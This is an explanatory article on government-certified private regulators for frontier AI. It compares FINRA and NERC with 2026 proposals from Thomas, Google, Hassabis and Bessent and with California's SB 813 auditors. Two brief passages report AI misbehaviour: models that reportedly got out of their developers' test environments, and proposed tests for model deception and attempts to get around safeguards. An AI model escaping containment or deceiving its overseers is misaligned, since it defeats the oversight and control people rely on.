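# Government-certified private regulators and self-regulatory organizations for AI

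## What it means to hand regulation to a state-certified private body

A state-certified private regulator is an organization outside government that writes, checks or enforces rules for companies with the authority or recognition of the state. "State" here can mean any government, from a national one to California's. The United States has governed its financial markets partly in this way since 1934. One private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), oversees stockbrokers, and another, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), oversees the companies that run the power grid. Congress has used the same model for futures trading and horse racing (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Legal scholars, technology companies and legislators now propose it for artificial intelligence, especially for frontier developers, the companies that train the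 most capable AI models. Laws and proposals define frontier developers differently, for instance by the computing power used in training or by a company's revenue and research spending.

The arrangement has three parties: a supervising agency, a private regulator and a developer. The agency is a public body that approves the private regulator on the state's behalf, oversees its work and can overrule it. This official approval is called designation, and it can expire or the agency can revoke it. The private regulator does some or all of the regulating. The developer either must follow the rules or can choose to have its work checked. In this field, "certification", by contrast, usually means a private regulator's formal finding that a model, product or firm meets its standards.

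The agency gives the private body authority over developers, and in nearly every version proposed for AI, the industry pays for its own regulation. This is one source of the persistent worry about capture, where a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public.

### Three forms

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its own industry under a supervising agency. The version most people propose for AI is a single SRO that every frontier developer must join. Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has been arguing for such a body since April 2026, lists its key features as compulsory membership, industry funding and an agency that can direct or veto what the SRO does. The rules have the force of law, and a member that loses a dispute can appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. The SRO is called self-regulatory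 because the industry drafts its rules and funds it, but the industry does not have final authority.

In another design, several private regulators compete for clients under government license. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes it in detail. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is at Anthropic, a company that such a scheme would regulate. The government sets the required result, such as a ceiling on the rate at which a bank's AI approves fraudulent transactions. It then licenses private regulators that can show they achieve that result, and audits them. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators but can choose which. Each regulator chooses its own methods, and Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will push regulators to invent better tools, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems.

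A designated auditor only checks a developer and reports what it finds. It makes no rules. California chose this form in its law SB 813, which calls such an auditor an independent verification organization (IVO). The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, defines an IVO as an AI auditor that a state agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Late amendments narrowed the law to this form. They removed a proposed state commission and the provisions for state-written safety standards, according to the trade association BSA, which welcomed the change.

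Actual proposals mix these designs. Google's plan, as summarized in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), would have a federally overseen body set standards, much like an SRO, but the independent audits it verifies would remain voluntary.

### The neighbors: voluntary codes and public agencies

An industry can also write its own code without the state. The Frontier Model Forum, in which most of the leading AI companies coordinate on managing risk, superficially resembles an SRO. Thomas (2026) notes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that it lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

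The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a harder case, because the government was involved. Six technology companies signed the one-page document on September 29, 2026. They promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the results. But the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026), and President Trump called it "morally binding," so a company that dropped its auditor would not be breaking any rule.

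The line between a code and a regulator is blurry. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article from George Washington University, puts private governance on a scale from voluntary codes to organizations with enforceable rulebooks, audits and real sanctions. A private body can punish companies without the state's help if they need its membership or certificate to do business. California's law is closer to the voluntary end than the word "designated" suggests, because the state decides who may act as an IVO but no developer has to hire one.

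At the other extreme, a public agency does everything itself. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she released in October 2026 but has not introduced as a bill, comes close. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies would need a public charter, a new federal authority would manage testing, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Hadfield and Clark find, however, that almost all government efforts to regulate AI have turned to outside standard-setting organizations for the technical detail.

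### Which tasks a government can delegate

Regulating a model involves at least five separate jobs, and a government can hand over any of them while keeping the rest. The jobs are writing standards for what counts as safe enough, testing the model (for instance, by trying to get dangerous instructions out of it), certifying that it passed, carrying out inspections, and punishing violations. Inspections cover the company more than the model, including its training practices, its security, and whether it follows its safety plan. The table shows who would do each job, following Thomas for the SRO, Hadfield and Clark for the competing regulators, and SB 813 for the auditor.

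| Task | Single SRO | Competing licensed regulators | Designated auditor (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing standards | SRO drafts, agency approves or rejects | Government sets the result, each regulator writes its own requirements | Outside the auditor's role, though it proposes its own methods |
| Testing models | SRO staff, or the developer under SRO rules | The regulator that the developer hired | The auditor, if a developer hires one |
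| Certifying | SRO | The hired regulator | Audit findings only, with no effect on the right to release |
| Inspecting | SRO examiners | The hired regulator, which the government audits in turn | The auditor, within its contract |
| Punishing | SRO, with the agency as backstop | The hired regulator | No power to punish |

Suppose a fictional developer, Halden, has trained a new model. Its staff find that the model scores high on a benchmark of knowledge useful for making biological weapons, and Halden wants to release it within weeks.

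Under an SRO, the law has already required Halden to join, and Halden may well have helped write the rule that now applies to it. Thomas works through nearly this case. A score above the threshold triggers further safety tests, and Halden must submit the results before release. If the results are inadequate, Halden has to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it releases the model anyway, the SRO can suspend the model and fine the company. If the SRO does nothing, the supervising agency can sue, provided Congress has given it that power.

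With competing regulators, Halden already has a contract with one of, say, four licensed firms. The government has set only the required result, perhaps that the model must not give an amateur significant help toward a weapon. Halden's regulator tests this by having biologists try to get dangerous answers from the model. Another might rely more on software that monitors how people use the model after release. Halden may have picked its regulator because the tests are good or because they are quick. The government audits the regulator rather than examining Halden's model directly, and the regulator could lose its license if models it passed keep falling short of the required result.

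SB 813 does not require Halden to contact anyone before releasing the model. If Halden hires an IVO, the auditor examines the controls Halden needs to comply with state law, which already requires the largest developers to write, publish and carry out a safety framework. The auditor may charge market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the verdict. If the auditor finds that Halden skipped tests its own framework called for, it can report this but cannot block the release. If someone later sues Halden over harm from the model, the fact that it was audited under a recognized standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. An auditor that misrepresents its findings or hides a conflict of interest risks losing its designation.

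A law can require developers to use a designated auditor. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill under which outside evaluators, registered with the Department of Commerce, would have to review each covered developer regularly. They would report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Halden could not avoid the audit under such a law, but the evaluator could not stop the release. Only the department could try to stop it, by asking a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

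### Why the question is live

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, along with a companion law, AB 1405, that creates a state registry of AI auditors. SB 813 does not require any developer to undergo an audit, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* overstates it. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has until the start of 2028 to write the application rules, so no independent verification organization (IVO) exists yet. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework the first in the nation, but Virginia's governor had approved a bill on IVOs in April, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (2026), *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent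 verification org*.

In July, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. AI companies had been complaining about improvised federal interventions, one of which led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models. A draft executive order calling for an AI SRO then circulated inside the administration but stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The voluntary Accord followed in September. In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts a push for bills on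 frontier model safety, though their scope and timing are uncertain under divided government.

### The main reasons and the main fears

People who favor delegation usually start by arguing that the details that matter for judging a model's risk sit inside the companies. By Thomas's benchmark, the engineers who can interpret those details earn roughly $1 million a year, more than government salary scales allow. Supporters also argue that a private body could update a test in weeks, while a legislature might need years. Thomas adds that binding common rules would stop careful companies from losing customers to careless ones, though this argument supports compulsory rules from any source, including a public agency. He concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency all of the SRO's advantages, but says that in practice it never does.

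Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical means to regulate AI well, which they call the technical deficit. Leaving the job to industry standards bodies, they say, creates a democratic deficit, because people whom voters cannot remove then make choices about values. They want public bodies to choose the goals and private ones to work out how to meet them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's AB 1405, made the simpler argument that industry cannot be left to "grade its own homework."

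The most common fear is regulatory capture. Two months after the reports of his FINRA-style plan, Bessent told a House committee that the large labs must not get "regulatory capture" (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). In a letter to Senate leaders that September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups asked that government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also called for mandatory independent audits, so they oppose private rule-writing but leave room for private auditing. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, allows SROs a narrow role but worries that they will crowd out public oversight.

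Others expect the opposite problem, that a private body will write stifling rules or become an arm of the government. The Cato Institute describes a shift toward government control in finance. After experience revealed gaps in the private regulators' work, Congress gave the SEC more power in 1975 to approve, change and add to their rules. The private organizations kept operating, but authority gradually moved to the SEC.

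## How FINRA and NERC work

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left the stock exchanges to police their own members. According to the Cato Institute, William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC a few years later, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door" that he hoped it would never have to use. Exchange rules did not cover the many dealers who traded "over the counter," directly with customers and with one another. In the Maloney Act of 1938, Congress invited those dealers to form associations and register them with the SEC. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the next year, and FINRA grew out of it.

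Joining NASD was legally voluntary, but members could refuse nonmembers the trade discounts they gave one another, and dealers struggled to compete without those discounts. From the 1960s the SEC directly regulated the firms that had not joined. Congress ended this option in 1983, 45 years after the Maloney Act, by requiring almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join. In 2007 NASD became FINRA when it merged with the arm of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated the exchange's member firms.

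According to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 individuals, whom it registers and tests. It had about 3,700 employees at the end of 2025, down from 4,200 a year earlier after buyouts, and it spent $1.7 billion in 2025, including its subsidiaries' costs. Taxpayers pay none of this. Fees on member firms bring in about 60 percent of operating revenue, and the rest comes from charges for services, including work FINRA does for stock exchanges under contract. Trading was so heavy in 2025 that FINRA's board returned $150 million to the members.

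### How FINRA makes a rule

FINRA staff draft a rule after talking to committees of member firms, and they often publish the draft for comment. FINRA's board, which includes both industry and public members, votes on whether to go ahead. FINRA then files the proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC generally has up to 240 days after publication to approve or reject it. Some changes, such as new fees, can take effect as soon as FINRA files them. Thomas notes that the SEC rarely uses its own power to change FINRA's rules.

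A recent proposal on brokers' side jobs went through most of these steps. In 2025 FINRA asked for comment on merging two rules about outside business into a single, narrower one. It revised the draft and filed it with the SEC, which had received more than 2,000 comments by April 2026 (FINRA, 2026). On May 1, FINRA amended the proposal again and the SEC opened formal proceedings to decide whether to approve it. The process had by then taken more than a year, even though the change was meant largely to reduce firms' existing obligations.

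### Examinations and discipline

FINRA examines the firms it considers riskier more often. It is moving some lower-risk firms from an exam every four years to one every six. In 2025 it carried out 970 of these routine exams and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern. Its computers also scan orders and trades across the stock and options markets, an average of 885 billion events a day. When the software flags a minor problem, staff may show the firm the data and let it fix the problem itself. Firms resolved 602 alerts this way in 2025.

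Most serious cases end in a settlement. If a broker contests the charges, a hearing panel decides, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The loser can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which has industry and non-industry members and also maintains the guidelines on penalties. The broker can then appeal to the SEC, which can reduce or cancel a sanction but not increase it, and finally to a federal appeals court. The order of these steps matters most to a firm facing expulsion, because a firm can hardly stay in business outside FINRA. A federal appeals court has said in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC reviews the case.

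In 2025 FINRA barred 187 people from the industry, suspended 235, suspended four firms and expelled one. It ordered firms and brokers to repay $17.1 million to customers. Its annual report lists $77.6 million in fines, while its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $74.2 million. FINRA keeps fines out of its operating budget and does not consider them when it sets pay, so its staff do not earn more when they impose larger fines. It spends the fine money on things like investor education and technology.

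FINRA brought 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, 22 percent fewer than in 2024, according to the law firm Eversheds Sutherland's annual count of published cases, reported by ThinkAdvisor (2026). The total of fines, restitution and surrendered profits rose 77 percent, to $154 million. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) connects the drop in cases to the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulation, but notes that the number has been falling for a decade, which is too long for the administration's approach to be the whole explanation. The count alone does not show whether brokers are behaving better, FINRA is resolving more problems informally, or it is looking less hard for violations. The higher dollar total is some evidence that FINRA has not simply become more lenient, though a few large cases can change that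 total a lot.

### Stanford and Madoff

FINRA's worst failures became public within a few months of each other. In December 2008 Bernard Madoff confessed to a vast Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. He had run it from a firm that belonged to FINRA. In February 2009 the SEC sued Robert Allen Stanford, whose bank in Antigua had sold about $7 billion of certificates of deposit, many through a Texas brokerage that was also a FINRA member.

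FINRA's board appointed a special committee to find out what its examiners had missed. In its 2009 report on the examination program, the committee most harshly criticized the handling of Stanford. Between 2003 and 2005, FINRA's Dallas office had received credible warnings from at least five sources that the certificates might be fraudulent. The staff did not pursue the suspected fraud, in part because they doubted that certificates issued by a foreign bank were securities, which would have put them outside FINRA's authority. The committee was less critical about Madoff, whose fraud was in an investment advisory business regulated by the SEC rather than FINRA. Still, examiners had regularly visited his brokerage and found facts that, in hindsight, they should have followed up. Madoff's standing in the industry had not helped anyone detect the fraud, though he had chaired the Nasdaq stock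 market in the early 1990s, when NASD owned it.

The SEC, a public agency, missed both frauds too. Its inspector general found in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had never uncovered the scheme, despite several examinations and investigations. In a later report, he found that SEC examiners in Fort Worth had suspected Stanford since 1997. The private regulator's narrower mandate added to the problem by letting its examiners stop at the limit of their jurisdiction, as they did in the Stanford case.

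### Brokers who reoffend

Large frauds are rare, so they are weak evidence of FINRA's everyday performance. The best evidence is *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru. It uses FINRA's public database of brokers to follow essentially all US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. It counts six kinds of entry in an adviser's record as misconduct, including customer complaints that ended in a settlement, final regulatory or criminal findings, and firings after allegations of wrongdoing.

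Seven percent of advisers had a misconduct record, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15 percent. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who did were working in the industry again within a year, often at firms that had more offenders than usual. Misconduct was more common in counties with many elderly people or low levels of education. Egan, Matvos and Seru suggest that some firms in effect specialize in misconduct and serve customers who are unlikely to check.

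These findings reflect badly on FINRA, which decides who may work in the industry and holds the records that identify repeat offenders. However, a settled complaint does not prove wrongdoing, because firms sometimes settle weak claims to avoid legal costs. The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether an agency supervising the same brokers directly would have removed more of them. FINRA also deserves some credit for publishing the records that made the study possible. But even without a comparison group, the fivefold figure means that a predictable group of people went on harming customers while registered with FINRA. FINRA has since adopted a rule, which the SEC approved in 2021, that lets it require firms with unusually bad records to set money aside or accept other restrictions.

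FINRA's leaders defended the model again in 2026, while officials in Washington were considering it for AI. Two federal regulators also supported it at FINRA's annual conference in May (FINRA, 2026). Michael Selig, the chairman of the federal agency that regulates futures markets, called modern markets "too complex, too fast moving and too interconnected" for government agencies to oversee alone. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins called self-regulatory organizations an important part of the regulatory system. Both officials rely on such bodies, and they offered no evidence on outcomes.

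FINRA's progress report describes a broker who repeatedly failed to log in to a trading platform around the time his firm noticed a strange order for a large number of shares. The firm's compliance chief called FINRA, whose fraud team found that the login page was fake and part of a market manipulation scheme. FINRA then worked with six more victims, warned the rest of the industry and passed the case to the FBI. This is a single example chosen by FINRA, but it shows an advantage of being close to the firms, because they call when something looks wrong. It doesn't show whether a firm would call as readily about its own misconduct.

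### How the grid got binding rules

NERC began in 1968 as a voluntary council of electric utilities, after a blackout across the Northeast in 1965. For decades, utilities followed its reliability policies by choice. On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, an alarm system failed without the operators noticing, and the failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. A joint US-Canadian task force found that companies had violated several of NERC's policies, and its first recommendation was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties for violations.

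Congress made reliability standards mandatory in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section has the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that regulates interstate electricity, certify one organization to write and enforce the standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, nearly four years after the 2003 blackout. NERC membership is voluntary, but the law binds every owner, operator and user of the high-voltage grid, and NERC keeps a register of them. The register listed 1,492 US entities as of June 2025, according to PolicyRisk's summary of a FERC notice.

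NERC hands much of the daily work to six regional organizations. Electricity customers ultimately pay for all of it through charges that utilities pass on, and FERC must approve the budgets. The combined budget for 2024 was $279.3 million, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Approves ERO 2024 Budgets*. That is about a sixth of what FINRA spends. WECC, the regional body for the West, reports that FERC has accepted the budgets for 2026. NERC's compliance reports do not give a total staff count for the whole network, but more than 260 compliance employees attended a training workshop in April 2025, according to NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program* (2025).

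### The industry votes, FERC approves

NERC's standards come from industry much more directly than FINRA's rules do. A drafting team, mostly engineers from utilities, writes a standard and publishes it for comment, and then the industry votes. Under the long-standing procedure, voters belong to ten groups, including transmission owners, power generators, large industrial customers, small customers and government bodies. A standard passes if at least three quarters of the voters take part and two thirds approve. Votes are weighted so that the biggest group cannot outvote the others. NERC's board then adopts the standard and files it with FERC. NERC has been reworking this process, and RTO Insider's *PRC-023-6* describes NERC's technical committee preparing for a bigger role.

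FERC can approve a standard, remand it to NERC for more work, or order NERC to write one on a particular subject. Unlike the SEC, which can write a FINRA rule itself, FERC cannot write the standard, and Thomas points out that it has no way to punish NERC for an inadequate response. One advantage of this weaker power is that Canadian provinces, which also use NERC's standards, are more likely to accept them than rules written by a US agency.

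Industry voters can slow a federal order, but their power to block one is limited, as the standards for solar, wind and battery plants show. These plants connect to the grid through electronic inverters, and some had shut themselves off during minor disturbances. In October 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write standards for them in three batches. In 2024 industry voters rejected one of the most important drafts, which covered how the plants must ride through a disturbance. NERC's board then used a special power meant for cases where industry voters block something FERC has ordered, and the standard passed that autumn after further revision. FERC (2026) records that NERC filed the second batch in November 2025, two years after the order. The agenda in NERC's *Board of Trustees Annual Meeting* (2026) listed other standards, on network security monitoring and incident reporting, for adoption in June,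 along with a proposal to cut the board to 11 trustees.

The regional organizations check compliance through audits and spot checks, concentrating on the companies that pose the most risk. Companies also report their own violations. The regional body and the company usually agree on a penalty, which NERC reviews and files with FERC, and it takes effect unless FERC steps in. FERC can also investigate and penalize companies on its own. The law allows penalties of more than $1 million per violation per day, but actual penalties are usually far smaller. Georgia Power recently settled for $175,000. In a much larger settlement, a utility that press reports identified as Duke Energy agreed in 2019 to pay $10 million for 127 violations of cybersecurity standards.

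### Is the grid more reliable?

No cascading failure on the scale of 2003 has happened since the standards became mandatory in 2007. The largest cascade since then, in the Southwest in 2011, cut power to 2.7 million customers. Blackouts as large as the one in 2003 were also rare before 2007, so their absence since then is only weak evidence that the standards work.

Winter storms give a better test. In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri disabled so many power plants in Texas that operators had to cut off more than 4.5 million people, some of them for days. NERC had been slow to require winter preparation. In January 2026, Winter Storm Fern brought long, severe cold to much of the eastern United States, and operators did not have to cut off anyone to save the grid. In *Testimony of James B. Robb* (Robb 2026), NERC's chief executive credited years of work on winterizing plants. He had an interest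 in that explanation, but he also told Congress that the storm was milder than forecast, that closed schools and businesses reduced demand, and that grid operators declared 26 energy emergencies, two at the highest level. About a million people still lost power because ice brought down local lines. Section 215 does not cover local distribution lines, so NERC has no rules for them.

Robb's larger message was that the risk is rising. NERC expects 13 of the 23 areas it assesses to have trouble meeting demand over the next decade, as demand from data centers and other large users outpaces new supply. NERC can do little more than warn about this, because section 215 gives neither it nor FERC the power to order anyone to build a power plant. It would be unfair to blame NERC for shortages it has no power to prevent, but binding standards alone don't guarantee a reliable grid.

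FERC has criticized NERC's pace. When it approved the 2024 budgets, Commissioner James Danly called for "a significant improvement in … speed and agility." In December 2024 FERC finished a five-year review and ordered NERC to report measures of how well it develops and enforces standards. NERC did so in its *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025). Enforcement has since sped up in at least one respect. The backlog of unresolved violations fell by nearly half in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). Five cybersecurity standards accounted for more than 800 violations that year, compared with 89 for the most-violated standard on operations and planning. Utilities may be careless about cybersecurity, or the cybersecurity standards may be detailed and easy to break in small ways.

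### Where AI differs

The most obvious difference is the number of firms. FINRA can expel a brokerage and its customers will move to one of about 3,200 others. Only a handful of AI models on the market would meet the membership threshold Thomas proposes, so suspending a single developer would remove a large part of the market. A regulator would find that threat hard to carry out, and the developer would know it. FINRA's use of industry people on hearing panels would also work badly. FINRA can easily find panelists with no stake in a case because it has thousands of brokerages to draw from, but with only five or six AI developers, every panelist with current industry experience would probably work for a direct rival. NERC's ballot also depends on having different kinds of voters, since companies that buy power vote alongside those that sell it. An AI body would have to create such groups,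 perhaps by giving votes to companies that build products on the models.

Both industries can also measure what they are trying to prevent. When FINRA orders restitution, it calculates what the customer lost. Grid planners commonly use a criterion of one day in ten years, which means roughly that a region should have enough supply that shortages force outages on no more than one day in a decade. *Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Moura and Hegerle, 2026) uses this criterion in judging which regions are at risk. People argue about the criterion, but they know what it would mean to miss it. Nobody has an equivalent for the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon or acts against its developer's instructions. An AI regulator can test for dangerous abilities, but it still has to use judgment to decide how much ability is too much.

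Problems are frequent in the industries that FINRA and NERC oversee. FINRA receives about 15,000 investor complaints a year, and NERC sees hundreds of violations, as well as energy emergencies that it grades on a three-step scale. Both can therefore learn from small failures, and outsiders such as Egan, Matvos and Seru can check their work. AI has begun to produce incidents, such as the models the Cato Institute mentions that got out of their developers' test environments. But the catastrophes that most worry people who want an AI regulator have not happened, so a regulator that is failing to prevent them may have a clean record until one does.

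In securities, electricity and AI, the government lacks inside knowledge, and one company's mistake can hurt the others, as it did when a fault in Ohio blacked out New York. That gives companies a reason to want their peers inspected. The reason may be weaker in AI, since many utilities serve separate territories and can share technical information with little risk to their business, while AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. NERC also had a head start, because utilities had been writing and following its standards voluntarily for almost 40 years before they became law.

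## Proposals for a FINRA-style body for frontier AI in the United States

Private regulation in finance and electricity took decades to become compulsory. In 2026, four proposals sought to put a similar body in charge of frontier AI much faster. Mark Thomas published his in April and a more detailed version on July 30. Google published one in June. On July 14, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, set out another in a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, and told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year. On July 17, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a fourth, from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

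### What prompted them

Thomas's first article proposed binding every AI developer at once because he was worried about competition between them. Anthropic had recently abandoned a safety guarantee for new models, saying it made little sense to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead." OpenAI had shortened its safety testing.

A June 2 executive order gave AI companies their own reason to want a regulator. In it, President Trump told agencies to set up a voluntary review in which a developer could give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

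The same month, the government intervened in ways that a developer relying on the June 2 order would not have expected. It placed export controls, which limit the technology that foreigners may receive, on Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its Sol model. Both companies called the moves excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg report. By the end of July the government had lifted both sets of restrictions after informal negotiations, Thomas writes.

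Then the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivals more expensive American ones, and AI-related stocks fell. Officials sped up work on clearer rules for the industry. People familiar with Bessent's plan told Bloomberg that it aimed to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI and cybersecurity and AI companies frustrated with the administration. Thomas had a different aim, which was to stop developers from cutting corners to keep up with their rivals. The companies and officials wanted more predictable federal action, and a regulator could provide that while demanding very little of developers.

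### How the four versions differ

Google calls its proposed body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) links to Thomas's April article and cites FINRA and NERC as models. It also cites the American Medical Association, an odd choice because doctors can practice without joining it.

The table below uses Thomas's July version. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run.

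| | Thomas | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations | The same figure at first, then a test of dangerous abilities | Any developer whose model reaches benchmark scores that the body sets | Not reported |
| Supervisor | New agency in the Commerce Department, built from CAISI | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal oversight, no agency named | SEC |
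| Testing before release | Compulsory | Developer attests that it did its own tests | Voluntary at first, compulsory later | Unclear |
| Power to block a release | Yes | None described | Yes, once testing is compulsory | Unclear |
| Foreign models | Covered, but their makers get no vote | Covered on the US market, with mutual recognition between countries | Covered | Not reported |
| Open-weight models | Agency tests and registers them | Not addressed | Covered | Not reported |

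The 10^26 figure refers to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a rough measure of size, and nobody defends it as a measure of danger. Google calls it both too broad and too narrow, and would use it only until there is a better test based on whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Hassabis would use benchmarks from the start.

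One practical advantage of counting training operations is that a company can calculate the number in advance, so it knows early whether the rules will apply. It can't know its benchmark scores until it has a model to test, so even developers that fall just below Hassabis's threshold would have to run the tests.

The proposals also differ on who can change the membership threshold. Thomas would leave this to the supervising agency, because the threshold determines who pays and who votes, and existing members would want to set it to their own advantage. Under Hassabis's plan, the body itself would choose the benchmarks and update them regularly. He expects the "Frontier Lab" label to carry prestige, so companies may want to qualify. But a body that defines its own membership could still shut out a newcomer or leave out a company that would rather not join.

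### Choosing a supervisor

Google would accept almost any department as supervisor, and Hassabis names none. Only Thomas compares the candidates. He thinks the SEC has unmatched experience of overseeing SROs but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He considers Treasury too far from the technology and thinks the Energy Department has no culture of regulating. In April he wanted a new agency that would leave CAISI alone. By July he thought a new independent agency would be the hardest option to get through Congress, and he proposed splitting CAISI instead. Its model-testing staff would become the core of the supervisor, which would stay inside Commerce but be separate from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate.

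Thomas concedes that Commerce tends to favor industry. Commerce also imposed the export controls on Fable 5, so his design would give the supervising role to an agency that has already acted without an SRO.

The Bessent plan's choice of the SEC looks weakest on secrecy. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and two colleagues point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI regulator's tests soon would, and a body with early access to every leading model would become a prime target for spies. The SEC's legal authority over the developers is also unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies in July, though each was considering going public, and the people who described the plan to Bloomberg did not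 explain what role the SEC would play.

### Testing and the power to block

Google's version would require the least of developers. Each developer would publish a safety framework covering its risk thresholds, security practices and incident response plans. Before releasing a substantially new model, it would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and run suitable tests. It could also hire an outside auditor once a year to check its procedures using a predefined set of documents. The developer could fix problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Google says the FARO could eventually require auditors to examine the models themselves.

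If Halden, the fictional developer, had a framework with all the right headings but lenient risk thresholds, it could truthfully attest that it had followed the framework. The early FARO would catch a company that broke its own commitments, but it could do much less about one whose commitments were too weak.

Hassabis goes further than his employer. At first, developers would voluntarily give the body up to 30 days with a model before release, the same period as in the June executive order. Once the body had shown that its tests worked, every frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, and signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. The body would replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their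 models to pass. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

The plan's strength depends on when the voluntary stage ends, but Hassabis sets no deadline and does not say who would make that decision. He writes that formal rules "could quickly follow." Companies that disliked the body's tests could keep arguing that the tests were unproven. A joint slowdown would also need legal protection, because competitors who agree to hold back products can violate antitrust law. Thomas proposes that Congress write an exception for safety coordination.

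In Thomas's design, a model would have to pass a set of safety evaluations before anyone used it, even if only inside the company. Examiners would also audit how the company chose its data, trained the model and monitored it after release. If a company disputed a finding, the SRO would first try to reach a settlement focused on fixing the problem. The SRO would mostly impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests, while the agency would handle major violations that called for large fines or pulling a model from the market.

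A regulator needs reliable tests to decide which releases to block. Nguyen and his colleagues write that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models soon score near the top of a benchmark, after which it no longer distinguishes between them, and a certificate may not fit a model that its developer changes a week later. This problem is most serious for Hassabis and Thomas, who would let test results decide whether a product can be sold. Google's proposal avoids it for now because it doesn't give tests that power.

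### Models from abroad and models anyone can download

Hassabis would apply his rules to frontier models from any country, open or closed. He does not explain who would submit a Chinese model if its developer refused. Thomas would put the burden on the American companies that offer the model. Cloud providers, resellers and businesses could not give customers access to a closed foreign model until the SRO had certified the US version. Foreign developers would have to meet the rules without a vote on them, as foreign companies already do when they list their shares on American exchanges.

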